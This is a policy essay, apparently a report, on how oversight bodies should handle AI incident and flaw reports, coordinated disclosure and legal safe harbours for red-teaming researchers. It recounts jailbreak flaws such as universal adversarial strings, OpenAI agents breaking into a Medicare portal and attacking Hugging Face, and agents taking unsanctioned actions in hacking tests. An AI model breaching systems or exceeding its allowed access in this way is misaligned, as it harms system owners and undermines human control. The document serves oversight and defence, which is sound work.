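The SEC tells its tipsters even less. It keeps investigations confidential, and the National Law Review advises people not to expect updates. This protects companies from rumours about claims that may be false, and it avoids alerting suspects. But silence also creates work for staff. The SEC's whistleblower office returned more than 3,500 calls from the public in the 2023 financial year, about 1,000 more than the year before, and callers' questions included the status of their complaints.

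The main objection to giving outsiders the same rights is the volume of reports. The lenient screen described at the start passes 517 of 10,000 reports. If staff spend one minute choosing a standard reason for each of the 9,483 rejected reports and half an hour writing to the sender of each report that passes, the replies take about 417 hours a month, or nearly three full-time jobs. That is a real burden for a small office but not a prohibitive one, and merging duplicates would reduce it.

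A more serious worry is that a reply could help an attacker, who might pose as a worried user to get confirmation that a certain prompt defeats a model's safeguards. Until the developer has fixed a dangerous flaw, the oversight body should tell the reporter only that the case is open and when they will hear more.

With that exception, outside reporters should get the same seven-day and three-month deadlines as insiders. They often hold evidence that staff will need later, and Markopolos offered the SEC more of it than its staff would accept. A reporter who hears nothing may also decide to publish, and the body then loses control of the timing. But three months is too long as a working target for AI, because the developer's logs and the model itself may be gone by then. The acknowledgement must also be accurate. If nobody has read the report yet, the body should say so rather than send a form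 letter that implies an investigation.

### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

A complaint from February 2026 shows how these rules would work in a dispute about documents rather than a model's behaviour. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

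Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the model was the first OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. For models with that rating, the framework requires safeguards against misbehavior by the AI itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

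OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability but conceded that it had no definitive test and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

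The allegation doesn't describe a critical safety incident, so it belongs with California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, rather than in the state's reporting portal. The owner there would first have a lawyer compare OpenAI's reading with the framework's text as it stood on the day of the release, which should take days. If the text required the safeguards for every high-risk model, the dispute about autonomy doesn't affect whether OpenAI followed its framework. If OpenAI's reading is right, the owner would then have to settle that dispute, which requires OpenAI's internal results and a specialist in testing AI agents. Because of the Madoff case, OpenAI's opinion of its own tests would not be enough, so the owner would also need an independent group to run the model on long tasks.

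Nobody outside the attorney general's office knows whether any of this happened. In February the office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and it doesn't appear to have announced a decision on the allegation since. If the Midas Project had filed a formal complaint on 10 February and the Directive's time limits had applied, it would have received an acknowledgement by 17 February and reasons by mid-May, or by mid-August if the case were complicated.

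The state has acted against OpenAI over a different matter, the attack on Hugging Face. It announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office added that it was monitoring the whole AI industry's compliance with California law. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic.

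On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, calling its safety promises deceptive and seeking a court order to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Officials did not necessarily reject the Midas Project's argument, because California's unfair competition law also covers business conduct that other laws forbid. The February allegation may have helped start the state's inquiries, or officials may not have read it.

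The attack in July was a good reason to reopen the Midas case, even if officials had closed it in the spring. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. The models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, and KQED reported that OpenAI had deliberately switched off their safety filters to test their hacking ability, so the attack doesn't show what the older model could do in February. But it makes it more urgent to find out whether OpenAI's indirect tests can recognise long-range autonomy before a release. If whoever opened the Hugging Face investigation in August had searched old cases by developer and type of safeguard, they would have found that question.

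## Passing reports to developers, other authorities and the public

Staff who confirm a flaw can rarely fix it, because only the developer can change its model. They have to decide whom to tell, in what order, and how much to share. Software security teams have long handled this through coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell those who can fix the flaw and then publish it after an agreed time.

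### How software coordinators disclose flaws

People often report a software flaw to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) when the vendor doesn't answer them, or when the flaw affects many vendors. Its staff check that the report is plausible, work out whose products might have the flaw and send the details to each vendor. They pass on the reporter's name too, unless the reporter objects.

CERT/CC normally discloses a flaw publicly 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix is ready. It may do so sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard that many products follow.

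When several vendors' products have the same flaw, CERT/CC brings the vendors into a shared online case, where they can exchange information and agree on one publication date. A vendor that releases its fix early puts its rivals' customers at risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. On the agreed day, CERT/CC publishes a note that describes the flaw, lists the affected vendors and explains how users can protect themselves.

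Other organisations allow more time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team allows seven days instead of 90.

Supporters of a short period before publication argue that vendors put off work without a deadline, and that users can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. Project Zero calculated that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, though they may have had reasons other than deadlines to speed up. Supporters of a long period argue that a rushed fix may fail, and that publication helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

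Which argument is stronger depends mostly on whether attackers already know about the flaw. If they do, secrecy mainly keeps their victims uninformed. The duplicate reports that the curl software project receives suggest that AI tools lead many people to the same flaws, which favours shorter periods of secrecy than were reasonable ten years ago.

### What changes for AI

A chatbot that runs on the developer's servers needs no extra time for users to install a fix. The developer can change it for everybody at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update.

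A fix for a model is often partial. A new filter might cut a harmful prompt's success rate from 80% to 5%, but that won't stop an attacker who keeps trying. Staff and the developer should therefore agree at the start on what counts as fixed, including how many attempts and rewordings the model has to withstand.

One flaw may also affect many companies' models. Longpre and colleagues call such flaws universal and cite a 2023 study by Andy Zou and colleagues. That study used open-weight models to find strings of odd characters that also made ChatGPT and its rivals answer harmful requests. Companies could block the published strings, but the same method could generate new ones.

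Researchers who had found flaws in several developers' models asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them. They often had to report to several places, each with its own form, because recipients don't pass reports on by default. Eight of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared do coordinate with other organisations, and nine provide for public disclosure. But many AI researchers didn't know that the channels existed, and few had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC.

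An oversight body can take over this work, but it can't send every report to every company, because each recipient adds to the risk of a leak. If each company has a 2% chance of leaking a dangerous prompt, telling five companies carries about a 10% chance of a leak, and telling 20 carries about 33%. Staff should first try the prompt on the public versions of the main models. They can then send it to the developers whose models fail, and send the others a general description with an offer of more detail.

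Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whose model was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. An oversight body with Hugging Face's records could have sent the times and technical traces of the attack to every frontier developer and asked each to search its logs. OpenAI might then have recognised its own agents before its monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July.

Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, are the hardest case. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the old copies, and users can remove the safeguards from the new version too, so a deadline achieves much less. Staff should also warn others who can reduce the harm, such as the websites that distribute the model and the companies that sell access to it. For the bioweapon prompt, these might include firms that make DNA to order and can screen their orders.

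Publishing the details may also help others exploit the flaw. A software advisory can usually describe a flaw without including a working attack, but an attack on a chatbot may be a single paragraph that anyone can paste. The body should decide separately whether to disclose that the flaw exists, publish advice to users and publish the prompt itself. It could do all three for Agent X, since users need to know which request to avoid and the prompt is of little use to a stranger. It should never publish the wording of the bioweapon prompt, even after a fix, because the same words may work on another model or an old copy of the same one.

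For flaws in hosted models, the body could reasonably start by giving developers seven days to put a temporary block in place and 45 days to make a lasting fix, then publish whatever is safe. These deadlines come from software, and nobody has tested them on AI. A developer that has to retrain a model may need longer, but it should have to explain why and show that its temporary block works.

### When to warn the developer

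CERT/CC can tell a vendor everything because it isn't investigating the vendor, but a regulator might be. A company that learns of an inquiry could delete records, prepare its employees' answers, or train the model to behave well on the prompts the regulator's staff are using. Even a request to preserve evidence reveals that somebody has complained.

Staff should usually accept this risk. A typical report is about a model behaving badly, not a company lying, and the developer can fix the fault and has the logs needed to explain it. The decision is harder when the developer's own conduct is in question.

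| Situation | What to tell the developer |
|---|---|
| A flaw with no sign of misconduct, such as Agent X's deletions | Everything it needs to fix the flaw, at once |
| A danger to life that the developer may have hidden | The flaw at once, the suspicion later |
| A past incident that the developer may have hidden, with no continuing danger | Nothing until staff have secured the evidence |
| A flaw that the reporter or the press has already revealed | Everything except the reporter's identity |

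Staff can often report a flaw to a developer without revealing that they suspect the developer of misconduct. Suppose an outsider sends them a dangerous prompt, along with evidence that the developer already knew of it when it told the authorities that no such prompt existed. Staff can immediately send the prompt to the developer and ask the developer to block it, without mentioning the false statement. The developer may still guess that it is under suspicion, but people could die if staff wait.

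When staff shouldn't tell the developer about a report, they should get what evidence they can from sources the developer doesn't control, such as the reporter, business customers or a company that hosts the model. The SEC failed to do this when it got Madoff's trading records from Madoff. California's Office of Emergency Services can't order a company to keep records, so it should consider involving the attorney general before it contacts a company it suspects of concealment.

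The harm grows each day that a developer isn't told about a problem. If 150 backups are lost each month, as guessed earlier, then about 35 more people would lose their files if Agent X's developer were told a week late. A senior official should therefore approve any decision to keep a developer uninformed and reconsider it each week. Otherwise secrecy will become a habit, because investigators are more likely to be blamed for a spoiled case than for harm that a warning would have prevented.

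The developer should also see the main findings before the body publishes them, because staff may have misunderstood the product.

### Referrals between authorities

The EU's AI Office needs a complainant's consent to pass a complaint on. Requiring consent makes sense for sharing a person's name, but it shouldn't block a warning about a danger. A form could ask at the start whether staff may share the report and, separately, whether they may share the reporter's identity. If the reporter doesn't want the report shared, staff should still be free to pass on facts that can't be traced to the reporter, such as a model's name and what it did. If somebody's life is at risk, staff should pass on whatever the other authority needs and tell the reporter afterwards.

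Under SB 53, California's emergency office and attorney general may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The list of recipients doesn't include foreign governments, so officials who want to warn the European AI Office would need other legal authority or have to ask a federal agency to relay the warning. It doesn't clearly include New York's new office either, although the two states will soon be collecting the same information about the same companies.

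The secrecy rules that protect a report don't always apply after it is passed to another agency. SB 53's exemption from California's public records law doesn't cover a copy held by a federal agency, which is subject to the federal Freedom of Information Act and that law's own exemptions. An agency passing on a report should agree in writing with the recipient how the report will be protected and whether the recipient may use it to penalise anyone. Agencies that agree these terms in advance can share an urgent report within hours.

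### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent had found and used a hole in an Australian government server, so in 2026 OpenAI had to warn the agency that could close it, reversing the usual roles. The dates come from Information Age and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
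| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw; the agency notifies the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

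Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, probably because of the time difference with the United States.

In the email, OpenAI explained that its model had used a public page, without a password, to make the server carry out instructions. The model had read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patients' records, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

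OpenAI reported a break-in by its own agent to Services Australia's inbox for security tips, where the message waited in the same queue as tips from the public. Writing to such an inbox is normal practice for a researcher who has only noticed a weakness, but Services Australia should have had a separate address for ongoing or confirmed breaches, with someone on duty to read it.

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account. Waiting has some merit, since an early notice may be wrong. But Services Australia needed to know only the affected page and the method to start fixing the weakness, and OpenAI probably knew both by mid-August. Until staff began repairs in mid-September, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

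OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), the company admitted on 6 October that it had botched the matter, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers.

The government was slow too, taking 12 days to ask for details that OpenAI had offered in its first message. According to documents described by Information Age, officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. They could have reduced that worry by replying on the first day and proposing a publication date, as a software coordinator would.

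More than one agency needed the warning. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI's models had accessed systems at four agencies in June. A central office could have checked all four at once and asked the rest of the government to look for similar activity.

A rapid Australian government review produced 18 recommendations, which ministers accepted in full on 10 November without publishing the review's findings. The relevant recommendation is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, which is weaker than The Express Tribune's headline, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has nevertheless promised a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce a bill next year, according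 to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

Another recommendation is to explore protections for developers "and others" who disclose incidents or near misses, modelled on Australia's Limited Use rules. Those rules restrict how agencies may use information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident, so that the company has less reason to fear punishment for disclosing it. Similar protections would encourage early notice but could leave a regulator with facts it can't use. An outside report of the same incident would then be especially valuable, because the Australian rules don't stop a regulator from acting on information it obtains independently.

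### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies and says others could still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, with Britain and Japan among the added countries. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, but neither includes Australia, the United States, China, Google or Meta.

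In the declaration published on Government.nl, the signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and call rapid alerts essential. Their wording on specific measures is weaker. They "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious ones among companies and governments, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline, name no office to receive alerts and provide no penalty for failing to report. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

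The declaration would probably have changed little in the Medicare case, even if Australia had signed, because OpenAI could have called a full account in September "timely". It could still help outside reporters, because the signatories want to share "material precursor signals of serious harm" as well as incidents. A well-documented flaw that hasn't hurt anyone could be such a signal. Governments that take the phrase seriously would have to accept reports of flaws, which most existing channels exclude.

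### What published totals should show

Most of this work is confidential, so outsiders can judge an oversight body only by the statistics it chooses to publish. They can learn very little from the total number of reports, which may rise because models are getting worse or because a newspaper printed the portal's address.

| Figure to publish | What outsiders can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Reports received, by type of reporter | Whether people outside companies use the channel |
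| Share read within one working day | Whether reports sit unopened |
| Cases closed, by reason | Whether one ground for rejection dominates |
| Time to close a case, and age of cases still open | How long reporters really wait |
| Serious reports found in audits of rejected ones | How often the screen misses a danger |
| Flaws passed to developers, and share fixed by the deadline | Whether reporting leads to repairs |

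The age of open cases belongs in the same row as the time to close a case because either figure alone can mislead. Suppose staff open 100 cases in January and have closed 60 by December, half of them within 40 days. The body could truthfully report a median closing time of 40 days, although it closed only 30 of the 100 cases that quickly and 40 are still open.

Small numbers in a published table can reveal identities. If the table shows one incident involving a hospital, local people may know which hospital it was and who complained. Removing that row doesn't help if readers can subtract the other rows from the total. Merging it into a broader category, such as health and social care, is better and keeps the total accurate.

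### California's first yearly report

SB 53 requires California's emergency office to report yearly to the Legislature and the governor from January 2027, but it doesn't specify a date for the first report. Information about incidents must be anonymised and aggregated. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that other laws prohibit it from revealing.

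Within those limits, the office is free to leave out how many reports the public sent, how many went unread, how long staff took to handle them and what happened after a referral. It may also describe incidents in very general terms, because so few companies train frontier models that even a short description could identify one.

The first report may therefore contain very small numbers, or none. If it shows no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing happened, whether serious events fell below the law's threshold, as officials said the Hugging Face breach did, or whether a member of the public described an incident in a message that nobody opened. The office could settle the last question by also publishing how many public reports it received and how many it reviewed. Neither figure would normally reveal a trade secret or help an attacker, and SB 53 doesn't forbid publishing them.

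## Legal risks for researchers and safe harbours

An oversight body that handles reports well can still receive few from researchers, because the tests that expose a flaw may break a contract or a law. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which its terms of service almost certainly forbid. Park and Thomas (2026) point out in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* that US and British computer crime laws don't distinguish malicious hacking from good-faith testing either.

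Lawsuits and prosecutions against researchers are uncommon, but even a small risk can deter them. A researcher with a 1% chance of facing a lawsuit that costs $100,000 to defend would have an expected cost of $1,000 for a report that earns them nothing. A graduate student can't spread that risk over hundreds of projects as a company can.

Some researchers quoted in Lawfare had abandoned projects or avoided whole subjects because of legal risk. Others had found flaws and kept them secret. One said they had refused a stranger's offer of a large sum for their collection of flaws and their silence. These accounts can't show how often researchers stay quiet, but private collections of unfixed flaws are dangerous even if they are rare.

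The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise or rule that nobody will punish good-faith research that meets set conditions. A safe harbour that removes one legal risk may leave the others in place.

### Terms of service and lost accounts

Developers' terms commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards or requesting certain kinds of output. A user who does so breaches a contract but usually commits no crime. The company could sue, though it would struggle to show it had lost much money. It is far more likely to close the account.

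The artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney's image generator would reproduce film stills almost exactly. Midjourney closed Southen's account, then two more that Southen had opened to finish the tests. Shayne Longpre said in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that researchers had lost accounts at many companies. Less prominent researchers also worry about their chances of getting a job at these companies. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the implicit threat of a ban is enough to discourage safety research.

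A ban can also cut a researcher off from saved conversations that an oversight body needs as evidence. Careful testers run the greatest risk of being banned, because testing for a rare failure may require sending the same weapons prompt 99 times, which leaves the same record as an attacker would.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Offenders can go to prison, and victims can sue, typically if they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

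The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to search a licence plate database. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, someone who types a forbidden question into a chatbot from their own account probably doesn't break the Act. This isn't certain, because the Court left open whether a limit that appears only in a contract can make access unauthorised.

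The risk is much higher for a researcher who reads another user's conversations, breaks into the developer's servers or tests an agent on somebody else's website. In August 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled an order that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose browser can shop on a user's behalf. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research law, the judges treated the agent as a tool and the user who directs it as the person accessing the site. They left Amazon free to sue for breach of contract and other civil wrongs.

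A researcher who sends an agent into a closed system can't blame the agent. If the agent breaks in without being told to, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the researcher intended the access, but the system's owner could still sue for negligence.

In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to its *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results mainly to make that type of product, or its users, safer. Prosecutors usually won't bring a case just because someone broke a contract or a company policy, according to SC Magazine's *DOJ won't prosecute good faith security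 researchers*.

Lawyers still advise caution. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) explains that defendants can't rely on the policy in court and that it doesn't stop civil lawsuits. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it without asking Congress.

The policy is also limited to security research, which is only part of what AI researchers do. A prompt that makes a chatbot reveal another customer's data exposes a security flaw, but a study of flattery or racial bias probably doesn't. Agent X's deletions fall in between, because no attacker is involved but users lose their files. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer at HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other organisations, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to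 support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and hadn't received it.

### Copyright and access controls

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally prohibits circumventing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. A model's software may also be copyrighted, so researchers feared that bypassing a model's safeguards would violate Section 1201.

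Every three years the U.S. Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201. In October 2024 it denied one for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Officials thought researchers didn't need the exemption because this kind of research mostly falls outside section 1201.

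The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, takes this to mean that common methods of testing AI don't by themselves break the law, but warns that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for research that isn't about security. For example, the existing exemption for security research would let a researcher decrypt the AI model in a toy to look for a way that strangers could listen in, but might not cover decrypting the same model to find out whether it tells children to keep secrets from their parents.

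Few outside reporters will face this problem, since most test models through a website. Those who do could owe $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Criminal penalties apply only to people who break the law wilfully and for financial gain.

The next review has started, and on 28 October 2026 the Copyright Office said it would recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which opponents had challenged (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). The exemption for good-faith security research is among those up for renewal (U.S. Copyright Office, *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*), so that protection should continue until October 2030.

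The Office has grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December and opponents by 22 February 2027, and final replies are due on 22 March. Any exemptions the Office recommends would start in October 2027. The deadline for proposing an exemption passed in August, so AI researchers whose work falls outside the ten classes will have to wait for the next review.

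### Personal data and illegal images

Models sometimes repeat personal details from their training data. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to reveal real people's contact details by asking it to repeat a word forever. A researcher who does this in Europe is handling personal data, and EU data protection law applies to anyone who decides why and how to do that, except for purely personal purposes. Regulators are unlikely to pursue someone who collects a few examples, hides the names and soon deletes the originals, but they are more likely to pursue someone who posts a thousand phone numbers.

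The company may also have to report a researcher's unauthorised access to personal data as a breach. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* suggests that authorising good-faith research in advance may help a company distinguish it from a breach under some privacy laws. This authorisation can't waive the rights of the people whose data the model revealed.

Sexual images of children carry the gravest legal risk, and a company's permission does not protect a researcher. US federal law requires a person to know about the images, although people often call possession a strict liability offence. A researcher who makes an image in order to report it has that knowledge, and a good purpose is no excuse. The law has a narrow defence for people who have fewer than three images, promptly destroy them or hand them to the authorities, and show them to nobody else. This defence covers possession, but not deliberately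 making the images.

Researchers can sometimes investigate without seeing anything illegal. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University found child abuse images in a dataset used to train image generators. He had specialist services compare its contents with digital fingerprints of known material. This method doesn't show whether a finished model can produce new images. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child safety organisations to test whether models can produce such images. Under a system like this, an oversight body could arrange for authorised specialists to run the tests, but it should never encourage the public to try.

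### Computer misuse law in Britain and the EU

Guinchard (2022) identifies a 2013 directive as one of the main sources of European computer crime law. The directive requires EU countries to make intentional, unauthorised access to computer systems a crime, at least in cases that aren't minor. Each country defines the offence in its own law, so a test that is lawful in one country may be legally risky in another. The EU's copyright rules also restrict circumvention, much as section 1201 does.

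Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime even if it causes no damage, and it has no general defence for research in the public interest. After donating to a tsunami appeal in 2004, the security consultant Daniel Cuthbert suspected that the website was fake and tried to reach other folders on its server. A court convicted him the next year, although he had taken nothing.

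The UK Home Office accepts reports of security flaws in its own systems through HackerOne, but Digital Watch's *UK Home Office’s new vulnerability reporting policy creates legal risks* warns that people could be prosecuted even if they follow the department's rules. An oversight body could easily make the same mistake if it opens a reporting portal without checking how people could lawfully obtain their evidence.

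Ministers announced in May 2026 that the new National Security Bill would amend the Act, according to Steelwise's *Computer Misuse Act reform is finally on the bill*. Steelwise expects the amendment to include a defence for good-faith security work. Jen Ellis, who advises the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. Members of the House of Lords have separately proposed requiring ministers to report within a year on whether researchers need a defence. A later issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) noted that the committee hadn't reached their proposal by early September.

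### What developers promise

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) compared the policies of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide at their "sole discretion" whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher who embarrassed either company would have had to trust it to be fair. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reported that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

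The 2024 paper called for two promises from companies. Under a legal safe harbour, they wouldn't sue over good-faith research that followed the security field's disclosure practices. Under a technical safe harbour, they wouldn't close researchers' accounts for such research. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, both promises should cover research that uncovers any kind of flaw, including all the outputs that a company's terms prohibit. That would cover the bioweapon prompt and the flattery study as well as security holes.

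OpenAI has since moved some way towards this by opening a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). But a bounty isn't a safe harbour, because it leaves researchers unsure what will happen to their accounts if a test falls outside the programme's rules. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI also commissions red-teamers, some for as little as five to ten hours a year, but the company decides whom to ask.

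Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in January 2026, covers people who test information systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability and do only what is "minimally required" to prove it. That limit suits an ordinary software flaw, which a researcher can prove with a single demonstration, but it poorly suits the Agent X case, where the researcher needed 20 runs to estimate the failure rate.

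The EU has obtained a broader promise through its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or threaten anyone with their findings. However, the promise is part of a scheme in which the developer chooses evaluators by published criteria, so a user who comes across a dangerous answer by chance can't count on it.

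### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can choose to adopt. New programmes get HackerOne's older safe harbour for software security by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version separately. Once they have, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off. A company can therefore take reports through HackerOne without promising anything about AI research, so researchers should check its page for the AI safe harbour badge before they start.

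HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* commits a company to treating good-faith AI research as authorised. The company won't sue researchers or report them, even if they bypass technical protections, and it gives them a limited exemption from its terms of service. If someone else brings a claim over authorised research, the company will support the researcher, presumably by confirming that it allowed the tests.

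HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith. If a company and a researcher disagree, they should look to common practice in the security field, and the company shouldn't withdraw protection afterwards because of the disagreement. This is a clear improvement on "sole discretion", but HackerOne doesn't say who would settle a dispute when both sides claim that common practice supports them.

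The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If a bank builds its chatbot on another company's model and adopts the safe harbour, it can authorise tests of the chatbot, but the model's developer could still close the researcher's account with it, and a cloud company whose servers the tests disrupted could still sue. The promise doesn't bind prosecutors either, although the bank's authorisation would make a hacking charge much harder to prove, since the offence depends on access without permission.

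HackerOne sells these programmes, so it benefits if companies think they need its badge. A company can instead copy a similar clause for free from the disclose.io project, whose *Safe Harbor* text covers hacking law, circumvention and terms of service.

### What a statutory safe harbour should contain

Only a law can protect researchers from companies that have not offered a safe harbour. Some European countries have begun to write such laws for security research, and their choices offer lessons for AI.

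Portugal's law requires researchers to avoid harm and to delete any data within ten days of the vulnerability being fixed, according to HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research*. The law also bans certain techniques, including phishing, malware and social engineering, which means tricking people into helping. A similar law for AI would need more careful wording, because many tests consist of tricking a model. A judge who read "social engineering" broadly could withdraw protection from a researcher who had lied only to a chatbot.

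Latvia published a draft in July 2026 that would protect people who look for flaws in important computer systems, as long as they don't overload a system or endanger its data. *Policy Pulse* criticises the draft because its operative text leaves out the researcher's intentions. A careful person could follow every rule and still lose protection if a fragile system crashed.

This problem is even more serious with AI agents, whose actions the tester can't fully predict. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 tests of agents' hacking skills, and in 10 of them the agents took unsanctioned actions against real systems. Since this happened in 8% of a government laboratory's runs, the law should require a student to take precautions within their control, such as using a test computer with no internet connection, rather than expect perfect results.

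| Element | A workable rule | What an oversight body could do without a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone who meets the conditions, whatever their job or training | Accept reports from anyone and publish its own test of good faith |
| Permitted conduct | Tests from the researcher's own accounts, repeated as often as needed to estimate a failure rate; agents stay offline | Publish examples of acceptable tests and answer questions beforehand |
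| Limits on data and harm | Copy only what proves the flaw, stop if a real system or person is affected, and delete personal data soon after the fix | Store sensitive evidence so that the researcher needn't keep it |
| Duty to report | Tell the developer or the oversight body within seven days of confirming the flaw | Issue a dated receipt that the researcher can show to a court |
| Account bans | The developer restores the account within ten days unless it can show misuse | Ask the developer to restore it, or negotiate a promise for all researchers |
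| Lawsuits and prosecution | No civil claim or charge over research that meets the conditions | Promise to take no action of its own, and tell prosecutors that the research met its test |

The time limits are guesses that legislators would need to discuss with researchers and companies. A ten-day limit for accounts, for example, still lets the developer block suspicious activity at once. The developer needs to be able to do this because it can't let someone keep collecting weapons instructions while it checks whether they are a scientist.

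Acting alone, the oversight body could mainly provide advice and evidence. A court may give weight to the body's published test of good faith but doesn't have to follow it. The body can't reopen an account, cancel a lawsuit or authorise a test that the criminal law forbids. It should state these limits on its reporting form, because a researcher who mistakes an official receipt for immunity is worse off than one who knows the risk.

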